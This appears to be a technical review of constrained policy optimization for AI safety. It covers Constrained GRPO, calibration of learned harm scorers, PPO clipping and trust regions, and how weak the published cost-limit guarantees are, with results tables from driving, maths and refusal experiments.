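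| $\lambda$ | Fast | Medium | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.51 | 0.30 | −0.90 |
| 0.625 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −1.72 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 10 | −1.71 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

When $\lambda$ is 0.625, the correct multiplier for the robot, the fast and medium speeds have equal advantages, as they should. But raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 10 does not discourage going fast any more strongly.

Within one group, the division scales reward and cost by the same factor, so it doesn't change the balance between them. It distorts that balance when an update averages over many groups. If all the answers in a group have the same reward, the group pushes the policy toward lower cost at full strength, even when $\lambda$ is tiny. If they all have the same cost, the group pushes toward higher reward at full strength, even when $\lambda$ is huge. When most groups are of these two kinds, changing $\lambda$ hardly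 changes the update.

One remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as the 2025 variant Dr. GRPO does. The advantages in the first example are then $0.25\lambda$ and $-0.75\lambda$, and the average update points along the gradient of $J-\lambda J_C$. The other remedy is to standardize reward and cost separately before combining them.

### Constrained GRPO's advantage and multipliers

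Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, chose separate standardization. Their method, Constrained GRPO, computes

$$A_i=\lambda_R\,\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}-\sum_k\lambda_k\,\frac{c_{k,i}-\bar c_k}{\sigma_{c_k}}.$$

For the four answers with equal rewards, the reward term is zero and the advantages are $0.58\lambda$ and $-1.73\lambda$, so the multiplier works again.

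Each cost $c_k$ is 1 if the answer breaks rule $k$ and 0 otherwise, which turns the cost limit into a rate. A limit of 0.01 allows one answer in 100 to break the rule. The weights come from adjustable numbers $z$ through a softmax,

$$\lambda_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_R}+\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad \lambda_R=1-\sum_k\lambda_k.$$

After each batch, a gradient step raises the weight of any rule that too many answers broke and lowers the weight of rules broken less often than their limits allow. The ratio $\lambda_k/\lambda_R$ corresponds to an ordinary multiplier, so weights of 0.8 on cost and 0.2 on reward act like a multiplier of 4. The weights always sum to 1, which keeps updates from growing too large. However, a rule the policy cannot satisfy may take nearly all the weight, and Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that one such rule can stall progress on the others.

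Separate standardization also changes the optimization problem. If one answer in a group of 16 breaks a rule, its standardized cost is 3.9, but if eight do, each has a standardized cost of 1. The method therefore puts extra weight on prompts where violations are rare. If training converges, the violation rate is still at its limit, but the policy may not earn the most reward possible at that rate. Girgis and colleagues concede that their update does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian objective.

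*GDPO* (2026) had already standardized the parts separately, but for several rewards and without cost limits. It adds the standardized rewards and normalizes the sum again over the whole batch.

### Gridworld, driving and arithmetic

Girgis and colleagues compared Constrained GRPO with a version that standardizes the combined score. In the first task, an agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal while avoiding lava and keeping its battery charged, with a limit of 1% on each kind of violation. Over five seeds, violations under Constrained GRPO rose toward the limits, and training was steadier. Under the other version, violations fell almost to zero early on and stayed there, although its multipliers stayed small.

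A test with fixed weights shows the same effect more directly. With the combined score, a weight of just 0.01 on lava almost eliminated lava visits. Cancellation explains this. When every episode in a group reaches the goal, the rewards are equal, so any positive weight on lava has full effect.

In the second task, the driving benchmark NAVSIM, a three-billion-parameter vision-language model plans a four-second trajectory. The reward covers progress and comfort. The constraints require the car to avoid at-fault collisions, stay in the drivable area and go in the right direction in 99% of cases. The table gives the benchmark's overall score, where 1 is perfect, and the share of real scenes in which the car stayed in the drivable area.

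| Method | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes | On drivable area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 | 78.9% |
| GRPO, equal fixed weights, standardized separately | 0.490 | 0.370 | 66.1% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 | 89.1% |
| Constrained, combined score | 0.743 | 0.436 | 88.7% |
| Constrained GRPO | 0.774 | 0.516 | 92.8% |

Constrained GRPO scored highest on real scenes, while PPO-Lagrangian scored highest on synthetic scenes, which start with the car badly placed. PPO-Lagrangian needed a second three-billion-parameter model as its value network. No method kept the car within the drivable area in at least 99% of test scenes.

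With the combined score, the weight on the drivable-area rule rose almost to 1 during training, yet compliance stayed below 99% and the car kept making more progress along its route. The same cancellation probably explains this, but here it affects the weight on reward. When all the trajectories in a group comply, their costs are equal and their scores differ only in reward, so normalizing within the group gives reward its full effect even if its weight is tiny.

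The third task tested Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The task rewards short answers, and the constraints require correct answers, the right format and an integer result. The table gives the share of correct answers on test problems, with the average length in tokens in brackets. The required share applies to every method except GDPO.

| Model | Required | PPO-Lagrangian | GDPO | Combined score | Constrained GRPO |
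|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.75 | 0.604 (347) | 0.629 (297) | 0.640 (247) | 0.712 (293) |
| 3B | 0.90 | 0.642 (753) | 0.770 (330) | 0.751 (335) | 0.802 (350) |
| 7B | 0.95 | 0.891 (328) | 0.768 (127) | 0.731 (120) | 0.887 (257) |

At 7B, Constrained GRPO nearly matched PPO-Lagrangian's correctness with answers 22% shorter and no value network. It also beat GDPO by 12 points, but GDPO was not required to reach a set level of correctness and wrote answers half as long. The combined version is a fairer comparison because it had the same constraints, and Constrained GRPO beat it at every model size.

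None of the models reached its required correctness on the test problems, though Girgis and colleagues report that all of them did in training and call the difference a small shift. The gap is six points for Constrained GRPO at 7B, but 22 points for the combined version, which is not small. They also give no measure of variation between seeds for the driving and maths scores, so the narrower leads are uncertain.

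*GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests Constrained GRPO on a harder safety problem. A 7B model acts as a family doctor who questions a simulated patient, orders tests, and then either treats the patient or refers them to a specialist. Before training, it failed to refer 89.6% of the patients who needed a specialist. Ordinary GRPO reduced this to 83.6% and Constrained GRPO to 82.1%, a difference of three patients out of the 201 who needed referral. Unnecessary referrals rose from 21.1% to 28.5% with ordinary GRPO and 26.1% with Constrained GRPO. Constrained GRPO also diagnosed more cases correctly (52.2% compared with 48.5%), but Chen and colleagues conclude that its safety is still far from clinically acceptable. They capped the safety multiplier at 6 to keep training stable, which may have limited how strongly the method could enforce the constraint.

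### When the scorer reports the wrong rate

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, points out that constrained GRPO uses a learned harm scorer both to compare answers within a group and to update the multiplier. The comparison requires the scorer to rank answers correctly, while the update requires its average score to equal the true rate of harm. A scorer can rank answers well and still misestimate that rate.

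Han trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, under limits of helping with at most 10% of harmful requests and refusing at most 10% of harmless ones. An open model with four billion parameters scored the answers, using its probabilities for "true" and "false" without any further training. The scorer ranked answers fairly well, but on harmless requests its average refusal probability was 0.18, when only 2% of the answers were refusals.

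Let $h$ be the true rate, $b$ the scorer's bias, and $\varepsilon$ the limit. The multiplier rises when the reported rate $h+b$ is above $\varepsilon$ and falls when it is below. Han's proposition lists the three states in which it can stop changing:

- Between zero and its cap, the multiplier rests only if $h=\varepsilon-b$.
- At zero, it rests if $h\le\varepsilon-b$, so the constraint is switched off.
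- At its cap, it rests if $h\ge\varepsilon-b$, and the cap determines how strong the penalty is.

For refusals, $\varepsilon-b=0.10-0.16=-0.06$. No policy can have a negative refusal rate, so the multiplier has to keep rising. With Han's step size of 0.5 and a reported rate of 0.18, the multiplier should gain 0.04 per update, or 3.2 over the 80 updates of a run. In one run it reached 2.8. Penalizing refusals this way also makes the limit on harm harder to meet, since refusing is often the safe answer to a harmful request.

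The one-line proof does not show whether training reaches one of these states. The bias can also change with the policy. Early in training, the scorer underestimated harm by 0.24. With that bias, the multiplier could stay at zero until more than 34% of answers were harmful.

Han tested the proposition with Jev, a commercial model built to give calibrated probabilities. Raising every probability $p$ to a fixed power changes the average but not the ranking. In every run, the base reward used the original scores, and only the penalty and the multiplier update used the altered ones.

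| Scores for the constraint | Final multipliers, harm and refusal | Harmful answers, three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated, $p^{0.3}$ | 10 and 10 | 7.1% |
| Unchanged | 1.42 and 0.45 | 7.5% |
| Calibrated | 1.84 and 0 | 5.8% |
| Deflated, $p^3$ | 0 and 0 | 12.2% |

The multipliers reached the predicted states in every seed (the table gives their values for one seed). With deflated scores, the constraint switched off and the model gave at least as many harmful answers as without a limit. Inflated scores did much less damage here, but the level of harm depended on the multiplier's cap of 10.

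### Calibration and a separate cost channel

To correct the average, Han used isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing function from scores to probabilities. Suppose four answers have scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, and their true labels are 0, 1, 0 and 1. The two middle labels are in the wrong order, so the fit replaces both with their average. The calibrated scores are then 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Their mean is 0.5, which matches the mean of the labels, while the mean of the original scores was 0.45.

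Fitting the open scorer took about 200 labels per question. A larger language model produced these labels by judging answers from various stages of an unconstrained training run. Calibration reduced both biases to about 0.01 on held-out labels.

In the example, the second and third answers have the same calibrated score, so GRPO could no longer rank one above the other. Han therefore keeps the original scores in the base reward and uses the calibrated ones only in the penalty and the multiplier update. These two uses are the two channels of "two-channel constrained GRPO". With Jev, using calibrated scores in the base reward as well raised harm from 5.7% to 7.0% in a single-seed test.

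Calibration alone does not stop the cancellation. On harmful requests the base reward is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of harm, so without calibration the penalized reward is $1-(1+\lambda)p$. Standardizing it removes the factor $1+\lambda$. The next table shows the share of harmful answers to prompts not used in training for ordinary GRPO and the two remedies, using the open scorer and averaging over three seeds.

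| Advantage | No limit | Limit, original scores | Limit, calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardize the combined score | 8.9% | – | 10.2% |
| Subtract the mean only | 13.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% |
| Standardize separately | 8.9% | 7.6% | 4.8% |

The limit worked well only with both changes. Under ordinary GRPO, the harm multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without reducing harm. With calibration, the cancellation is no longer exact, but a large multiplier then makes the advantages depend mostly on the calibrated scores, which don't reflect some differences between answers. This may be why harm rose to 10.2%.

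### Held-out harm and the missing equilibrium

The fall in harm from 8.9% to 4.8% was measured on 1,037 adversarial prompts from MM-SafetyBench, FigStep, JailbreakV-28K and MOSSBench. Harm was lower than under ordinary GRPO in all three seeds and on all four benchmarks. The 95% confidence interval for the average reduction was 3.2 to 5.1 percentage points. On HADES, which was not used for training or calibration, harm fell from 28.9% to 12.8%. This is still above the 10% limit, but that limit applies only to the training prompts.

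The refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 1.3% to 4.0% on 100 held-out queries, but stayed at or below 2% on a larger set of 400. An untrained model instructed to decline harmful requests gave 5.0% harmful answers but refused 25% of the held-out harmless queries.

The same language model labelled the calibration data and judged the final answers, so calibration could have been biased towards that model's criteria for harm. Han checked this by fitting the calibration to another model's labels, with the mean-only advantage. Harm was 6.6% instead of 6.1%, so the choice of labeller made little difference. A human annotator agreed well with the main judge on 200 answers. Under a stricter judge that could see the images, calibration also reduced harm greatly, from 20.8% to 12.6% in one seed, but the rate was still above the 10% limit.

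It is less clear that the limit itself determined the final rate. In one calibrated run, the judge labelled every training answer, and it labelled 3.2% of those from the last 20 updates as harmful. At that rate the multiplier should still have been falling, so longer training might have let harm rise back toward 10%, the rate at which it settles under the proposition when the scorer is unbiased.

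Neither Han nor Girgis and colleagues tested models above eight billion parameters or examined whether a policy learns to exploit a learned scorer during long training. Neither compared their method with a fixed hinge penalty like P3O's. Group size also needs testing, because when violations are rare, many groups contain none to compare with the safe answers. If 1% of answers break a rule, a group of 16 contains no violation 85% of the time. Han partly avoided this problem by choosing 120 harmful training prompts that the initial model sometimes answered safely and sometimes harmfully.

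### Learned multipliers against simpler rules

Other 2026 studies tested whether adjusting the multiplier during training helps. In *CARGO-VL*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions from an image and a text that may disagree, and to decline when both are wrong. When the sources conflicted, the share of answers that matched neither was 19.6% with fixed penalties and 7.3% with learned multipliers, over three seeds. The comparison used only one pair of fixed penalties, so better-chosen ones might have done as well.

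Jiang and colleagues subtract the costs before standardizing, and they use groups of two answers. The answer with the higher score therefore always gets an advantage of 1 and the other gets −1, however far apart the scores are. As a result, the multipliers can affect an update only by changing which answer scores higher.

*SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot arms inside a learned video simulator and standardizes reward and cost separately. On one task, holding the multiplier constant raised the success rate from 60% to 68% but lowered the collision-free success rate from 48% to 46%. The multiplier's starting value had a much larger effect on collision-free success, which was 58% with a starting value of 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. Training lasted at most 100 updates, too few for the multiplier to correct a poor starting value.

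*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to keep language-model agents within a budget of tokens, steps or tool calls. All of them used Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation that could otherwise cancel the penalties. One method learned a separate multiplier for each budget, based on how often the agent exceeded it, so that compliance with generous budgets could not offset violations of tight ones. Its within-budget success rate averaged 7.5 percentage points below that of the best method at each budget. Giving no reward to any attempt over budget left a gap of 3.3 points. A learned multiplier combined with a penalty for the size of the excess did best, with a gap of 2.9 points. Each setting used a single training seed, so the order of the last two methods could easily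 change.

*Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) avoids cancellation by adding a penalty after standardization. The paper's controller manages a hybrid vehicle whose battery must end a trip close to a target charge. It met the target in 75.4% of cases, compared with 27.4% for PPO-Lagrangian. The constraint applies only at the last of 3,605 steps, which makes the cost especially hard for PPO-Lagrangian's value network to predict.

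## Which safety guarantees survive the simplifications

Papers on constrained policy optimization use "guarantee" for results of very different strength. CPO's theorem bounds the cost after every update, so it would also limit the cost an agent incurs while learning in the real world. CRPO's theorem covers only the policy the algorithm returns, not the policies used during training. The exactness results for P3O and CSPO show that the constrained problem's optimum is still optimal after the penalty is added, but not that gradient steps will find it. PCRPO's theorem doesn't involve the cost limit.

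### The size of CPO's bound

CPO makes the strongest of these promises, but the number it promises is large. Take $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.02$, and suppose that the new policy's average cost advantage is at most 0.1 in every state. The permitted excess over the limit is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\cdot0.02}\cdot0.99\cdot0.1}{(1-0.99)^2}=198.$$

Typical limits are between 20 and 100. If the agent incurs a cost of at most 1 per step, its discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing. CPO's setting of $\delta=0.01$ lowers the excess it allows only to 140. Lowering it to 2.5, a tenth of a limit of 25, would require a $\delta$ of about 0.000003.

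The horizon matters more than the trust region. With $\gamma=0.9$, the same formula gives 1.8. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* reports that its own extension of the bound also loosens as $\gamma$ approaches 1 unless the trust region shrinks too. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) proves a version with a safety margin, created by adding an extra cost during training. The error term has the same form as before, so in this example the margin would have to reach 198 for the theorem to guarantee that the cost stays under the limit.

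The original guarantee was already numerically weak, so less is lost by using first-order or clipped-objective methods than their critics sometimes imply. The bound still shows which settings make an update riskier.

### Fitted networks and delayed multipliers

FOCOPS has the same bound for its ideal policy, but the agent runs a network that only approximates that policy. A network that is close to the ideal policy in KL divergence can still have a very different cost.

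Suppose a robot walks along a ledge and, once it slips, incurs a cost of 1 at every later step. If the ideal policy slips with probability 0.001 per step, its discounted cost is about 9 at $\gamma=0.99$. If the network slips with probability 0.01 per step, its discounted cost is about 50. Yet the KL divergence from the network to the ideal policy is only 0.014 on the ledge, which is inside a typical trust region.

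The cost surrogate would reveal this change, because slipping has a very high cost advantage, but FOCOPS's stopping rule looks only at the divergence.

FOCOPS and CUP also replace the exact multiplier with a delayed running estimate, so even their target policy can exceed the limit, as it did for the three-speed robot.

### What clipping controls

PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and most of the language-model methods replace the KL limit with PPO's clipped objective. Clipping removes the incentive to move the probability ratio between the new and old policies outside the clipping range, but it doesn't guarantee that the ratio stays inside.

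The three-speed robot's first clipped update gave the fast, medium and slow speeds probabilities of 0.24, 0.36 and 0.40. The objective is flat beyond those values, so a policy with probabilities 0.64, 0.36 and 0 scores the same, although its cost is 0.712, more than twice the limit. The KL divergence from the old policy to this one is infinite, because the new policy never picks slow, which the old policy picked half the time. An optimizer that takes small steps will stop near the first policy, but a large step can land on the second, where the objective provides no gradient to move the policy back.

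With a neural network, even small steps can push a ratio out of the band. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) proved in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* that a ratio can keep moving outward after clipping has removed its own gradient. Other samples in the batch change the same parameters, and an optimizer with momentum keeps following earlier gradients. The ratio moves further out if the combined gradient points the wrong way, which it did in 25% to 45% of cases across their tasks.

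A sampled ratio inside the band doesn't bound the KL divergence. Suppose the robot's data contain only the medium action. A policy that keeps medium's probability at 0.3 and moves all of slow's probability to fast has a sampled ratio of exactly 1, but its cost is 0.76.

*Simple Policy Optimization* treats this as an extreme case, since real batches contain many samples. The average of $|r-1|$ over the old policy's actions is twice the total variation distance ($D_{TV}$ in CUP's bound), which is half the total absolute difference in action probabilities. If every ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, this distance would be at most 0.1. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) also finds that bounded ratios would enforce a trust region in total variation, though not in KL divergence.

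*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) makes the stronger claim that clipping with width $\epsilon$ keeps the KL divergence within $\epsilon^2/2$. For $\epsilon=0.2$ this is 0.02, the threshold at which FOCOPS and CSPO stop an update. The formula is only approximate, since the robot's first clipped policy, with every ratio at the edge of the band, has a divergence of 0.0204. More seriously, the proof assumes every ratio stays inside the band.

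For robots with continuous actions, the assumption that every probability ratio stays inside the clipping band can fail for every possible update. These robots usually draw their actions from a Gaussian distribution. *Ordered Policy Optimization* (Cho and Xu, 2026) proves for a linear control problem that the old policy is the only Gaussian policy that keeps every ratio inside the band. Any change to the mean or width makes the ratio too large or too small for some extreme action.

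### Measured ratios and divergences

Wang and colleagues measured how far the ratios went on six simulated robot tasks with ten seeds each. The band was 0.8 to 1.2, but the largest ratio exceeded 4 on every task. On Hopper, Reacher and Walker2d, more than 30% of the ratios were outside the band at the end of an update. ("Simple Policy Optimization" cites these experiments for ratios as high as 40, but in the original that figure is a KL divergence, from a version with a much wider band.)

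Widening the clipping band to 0.4–1.6 or removing clipping altogether made the ratios and divergences much larger and caused training to fail on all six tasks.

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) reports a more favourable result for the average divergence. On a humanoid robot, PPO's largest ratios also broke the band consistently, but its average KL divergence stayed under control relative to TRPO's limit of 0.07. The paper points out that every ratio equals 1 at the start of an update, so the first step is the same with or without clipping, and how far the policy moves therefore depends heavily on the optimizer. Without extras such as reward scaling and a falling learning rate, PPO's divergence rose during training, whereas with them it peaked halfway through and then fell.

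*On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) reports that PPO without clipping kept the average divergence small on eight tasks. The unclipped version had its own tuned settings, including a small learning rate, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the failures that Wang and colleagues saw. Careful tuning can apparently achieve much of what clipping does.

These results matter for safety because CPO's bound requires a limit only on the average divergence over states, which a few extreme ratios don't necessarily exceed. But the results come from well-tuned runs, and nothing in the clipped objective would keep a badly tuned run within that limit.

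The early-stopping rules in FOCOPS, P3O and CSPO come closer to what the theorem requires because they measure the divergence directly. They usually stop only after a step has crossed the threshold and don't undo that step, so the final divergence can somewhat exceed the threshold. CSPO also needs small steps because the error in its linear estimate of the cost grows with the square of the step size.

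### Clipping with a large vocabulary

A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, most of them very unlikely. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that clipping limits the wrong changes in this setting. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100 and clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, although only about 1% of the total probability has moved. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, 19% of the total probability has moved, but the ratio of 0.81 is still within the clipping range.

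The second case could matter a great deal for safety. If the common token begins a refusal to a harmful request, the chance that the model starts some other answer has risen from 1% to 20% without triggering clipping.

Qi and colleagues also adapt the bound on surrogate error to text. For answers of up to $T$ tokens and scores of size at most $\xi$, the error is at most $2\xi T(T-1)D^2$, where $D$ is the largest total variation distance at any token. Applying the theorem to a negative cost gives an upper bound on harm. With 500 tokens and $D=0.1$, however, the error bound is 4,990 times the largest possible cost. A second bound instead sums the average distance at each token. It is tighter for long answers, but with an average distance of 0.001 per token, the error bound is still $2\xi$ over 500 tokens.

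*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that ignoring a token's gradient does not reduce the existing divergence. The method therefore excludes the whole answer from the update if any token is outside the trust region.

### Replacements for clipping

Truly PPO (Wang et al.) subtracts a KL penalty whenever a state's divergence exceeds a threshold and the change would improve the objective. The penalty moves the policy back toward the old one, while clipping only removes the incentive to move further away. Truly PPO earned about 15% more reward than PPO on Hopper and 25% more on Walker2d. The proof that its reward never falls requires a penalty weight of 39,600 times the largest advantage at $\gamma=0.99$, but the experiments used a weight of 5.

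"Simple Policy Optimization" replaces clipping with a squared penalty on each sample:

$$rA-\frac{|A|}{2\epsilon}(r-1)^2.$$

This expression peaks at $r=1+\epsilon$ for a good action and at $r=1-\epsilon$ for a bad one, and it decreases on either side of the peak. For the three-speed robot, the two policies that tied under clipping now score 0.035 and −1.545, and this large gap pushes the optimizer away from the dangerous one.

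Qi and colleagues keep the structure of PPO but use an estimate of the divergence at each token to decide whether to block that token's update. The simplest estimate is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. In tests with a 30-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, this version trained more stably than GRPO and scored higher. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the method still applies the same threshold at every position in the text.

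Cho and Xu question whether a fixed band is the right target. In their control example, most ratios fall outside 0.8 to 1.2, yet the surrogate estimate is reliable. An estimate becomes unreliable when a few very large ratios dominate the average. Their method sorts the ratios in each batch and sets separate limits for the most extreme ones.

None of these papers tests its replacement under a cost limit, so we don't know how much it would reduce violations.

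### Convergence proofs for clipped updates

*Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2026) provides some theoretical support for clipping. The paper studies a planner that samples whole action sequences, simulates them, and shifts its sampling distribution toward the better ones. It proves that the error from clipping grows only with the square of the distance moved, so clipping preserves the correct gradient at the start of an update. After $K$ updates, the smallest squared gradient is at most of order $1/K$.

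The proof assumes exact averages and Gaussian distributions of fixed width. The setting also removes the main difficulty of reinforcement learning, the error caused by a change in the states the agent visits. Every sequence starts from the same known state, so reweighting old samples gives the exact value of a new distribution.

The clipped objective never overstates the improvement in this setting or for the three-speed robot, which has only one state. The policy with a cost of 0.712 does earn more reward, 0.82 instead of 0.35. Clipping the reward objective therefore safeguards reward but doesn't protect against cost. P3O's clipped cost loss never understates the surrogate cost, and it correctly puts the same policy 0.412 over the limit.

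*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves a convergence theorem for PPO-Lagrangian. The method turns rules such as "stop at a red light until it turns green" into costs. The analysis treats clipping and repeated passes over the data as a bounded bias in the gradient, but doesn't derive its size from the clipping width. Under this assumption, the policy and the multiplier come close to a stationary point on average over training.

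The error for the multiplier includes a term for the largest possible violation, and this term doesn't shrink with more training. The quantity being bounded can never exceed the largest violation anyway, so this half of the theorem may not guarantee anything.

### A violation bound without its divergence limit

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, September 2026) gives a bound that shows how the missing trust region affects a current method. The method trains robots to keep working when an attacker slightly alters their observations. Its constraint limits how much return the worst attack can take away, rather than a cost such as collisions.

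The full constraint includes a term for the distance between the old and new policies. Andam and colleagues leave it out to avoid overly cautious updates, and they bound the resulting violation. For one of their methods, the loss of return can exceed its limit by at most

$$\frac{4R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar D_{TV},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step and $\bar D_{TV}$ is the average total variation distance between the old and new policies. The proposition assumes that a separate limit keeps the two policies close. The code then replaces that limit with PPO's clipping.

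Clipping doesn't enforce such a limit, so the code doesn't meet the proposition's assumption. Even if every ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, the bound would allow an excess of 4,000 at $\gamma=0.99$ and $R_{\max}=1$, where no policy's return can exceed 100.

The method can still work well without its guarantee. On HalfCheetah, its return under the worst attack tested was 4,802, compared with 3,796 for the same penalty with a fixed weight. On Walker2d, the returns were 3,866 and 401, and on Hopper the fixed weight did slightly better. These results cover only the attacks tested, so they don't establish a bound for every attack.

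### Learned advantages and sampled costs

Every theorem so far also depends on quantities that the algorithm can only estimate. "Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization" states that its bounds, like CPO's, do not account for errors in the estimated advantages and cost returns.

Small errors in the advantages can matter because the surrogate divides the average advantage by $1-\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.99$, an average error of 0.05 changes the predicted cost by 5. These errors don't simply cancel out, because the optimizer makes an action more likely when the value network underestimates its cost.

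The current policy's cost is a sample average too. If a batch contains 20 episodes whose costs have a standard deviation of 25, the standard error of the average is 5.6. A policy with a true cost of 30 would then appear to meet a limit of 25 about 19% of the time. Estimating the cost to within 1, with 95% confidence, would take about 2,400 episodes. At 1,000 steps per episode, that is 2.4 million steps for one check, about a quarter of a training run in the CSPO experiments.

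This error affects each method differently. CRPO may choose the wrong kind of step, and P3O may switch its penalty off too early. A Lagrange multiplier smooths the noise over many batches but responds with a delay.

### Average and last-iterate guarantees

Even with exact costs and gradients, most convergence theorems for primal-dual methods cover only the average over training, not the final policy that people deploy. For the idealized PPO-Lagrangian robot, the final policy always has a cost of either 1 or 0.2.

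A last-iterate guarantee covers the final policy itself. In October 2026, Lu and colleagues proved one for a primal-dual method that takes a single natural-gradient step between updates of the multiplier $\lambda$. The method adds a bonus for randomness with weight $\tau$ to the combined objective $R-\lambda C$.

The bonus removes the cause of the robot's cycle. Without it, the best policy jumps from always fast to always medium as $\lambda$ passes 0.625, and no value of $\lambda$ makes the right mixture the only best policy. With the bonus, the best policy weights each speed by $\exp((R-\lambda C)/\tau)$, which changes smoothly with $\lambda$. For $\tau=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.855$, the robot goes fast with probability 0.133, medium with 0.836 and slow with 0.031. Its cost is 0.3 and its reward is 0.551, compared with the best possible 0.5625. A smaller $\tau$ would bring the reward closer to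 0.5625 but make the policy more sensitive to changes in $\lambda$.

Lu and colleagues also shrink the multiplier $\lambda$ slightly at each update, multiplying it by $1-\beta\mu$, where $\beta$ is its step size and $\mu$ is a small constant. This steadies the multiplier but changes the value it settles at. If $\lambda$ stops changing, the cost exceeds the limit by $\mu\lambda$, so the guarantee allows a small violation.

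The method takes about $1/\epsilon^5$ gradient evaluations to bring both the reward shortfall and the constraint violation within $\epsilon$. A good starting policy reduces this to $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many evaluations. With $K$ policy steps per change of the multiplier, the exponent becomes $2+3/2^K$, which is 2.75 for two steps and approaches 2 as $K$ grows. Many earlier last-iterate results assumed that the agent could start in any state. The new proof works without this assumption and allows several constraints.

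On a two-action problem, the ordinary primal-dual method kept oscillating, while the new method settled at the best feasible policy. The theory covers policies with a separate parameter for each state and action, and policies that depend linearly on fixed features. It doesn't extend to deep networks or clipped updates.

### The guarantees side by side

The table gives the main result for each method. "Exact" means that the theorem uses true costs and advantages instead of estimates.

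| Method | What is proved | For which object | Main assumptions | What the code drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Cost at most $d$ plus an error term after each update | Exact solution of the update | Exact advantages; the update has a solution | Exact solution; a line search checks estimated costs |
| FOCOPS | Same bound as CPO | Ideal policy, before fitting | Feasible current policy; best multipliers | Best multipliers; exact fit |
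| CUP | Bound on cost after each update, sound only without multi-step advantages | Exact projection | Exact value function | Allowance for surrogate error; cost test on the new policy |
| P3O | Same solution as the constrained problem | Best policy for the penalized problem | Weight above the optimal multiplier; freely chosen action probabilities | Unclipped losses; the new policy's own states |
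| CRPO | Reward shortfall and violation of order $1/\sqrt T$ | Random pick from the policies that passed the cost test | Natural gradient; separate parameters; accurate $Q$ | Equal natural-gradient steps; the random pick |
| PCRPO | Each combined update raises $J-J_C$ | One update in the slack zone | Exact, smooth gradients | Exact gradients; the theorem never included the limit |
| CSPO | Penalty leaves the constrained problem's first-order solutions unchanged | Feasible policies that satisfy first-order conditions | Differentiable reward and cost | Exact gradients; unclipped losses |
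| PPO-Lagrangian | Average closeness to a stationary point, with an error that remains | All policies in training | Bounded gradient bias and multiplier | Any check on the size of the bias |
| Primal-dual method of Lu and colleagues | Reward shortfall and violation within $\epsilon$ | Final policy | Separate parameters or fixed linear features | Does not apply to deep networks |
| RePO | Same problem as requiring every answer to be safe | Best policy with an unlimited multiplier | Accurate cost model | Unlimited multiplier; rectified advantages |
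| CS-RLHF | Average cost at most $\epsilon$ over the limit | Best policy for the penalized problem | Penalty weight of at least $2R_{\max}/\epsilon$ | The required weight; 20 in the experiments |
| Constrained GRPO | The multiplier can rest only where the reported rate meets the limit, or at zero or its cap | Multiplier | Fixed bias in the harm scorer | Fixed bias; no proof that training settles |

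## How the methods compare in other people's tests and on larger models

Published scores for one method on one task can differ by a factor of eight. On Humanoid, with a cost limit of about 20, Zhang and colleagues report a reward of 4530 for FOCOPS and 3953 for CPO. Yang and colleagues, who tested both methods against CUP, report 543 and 327. On the task where a four-legged robot runs in a circle, FOCOPS earned 966 in its own paper and 232 when Zhang and colleagues compared it with P3O.

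### Why the Humanoid scores disagree

Small differences in training lead to large differences in score on Humanoid. The simulator gives the robot 5 points for every step it stays upright, and an episode ends when it falls or after 1,000 steps. A score near 4500 means the robot stayed upright for most of the episode, while a score near 500 means it fell after about 100 steps. Most of the gap between the papers' scores therefore comes from whether the robot learned to stay upright.

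The low scores came from the longer runs. Yang and colleagues trained for 2.5 million steps, compared with one million in the FOCOPS paper, but made almost the same number of policy updates, about 500, because they collected more data for each one. Longer training can make that much difference, but by raising the reward. In *OmniSafe*, Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained plain PPO on Humanoid and got a reward of 1106 after one million steps and 9116 after ten million.

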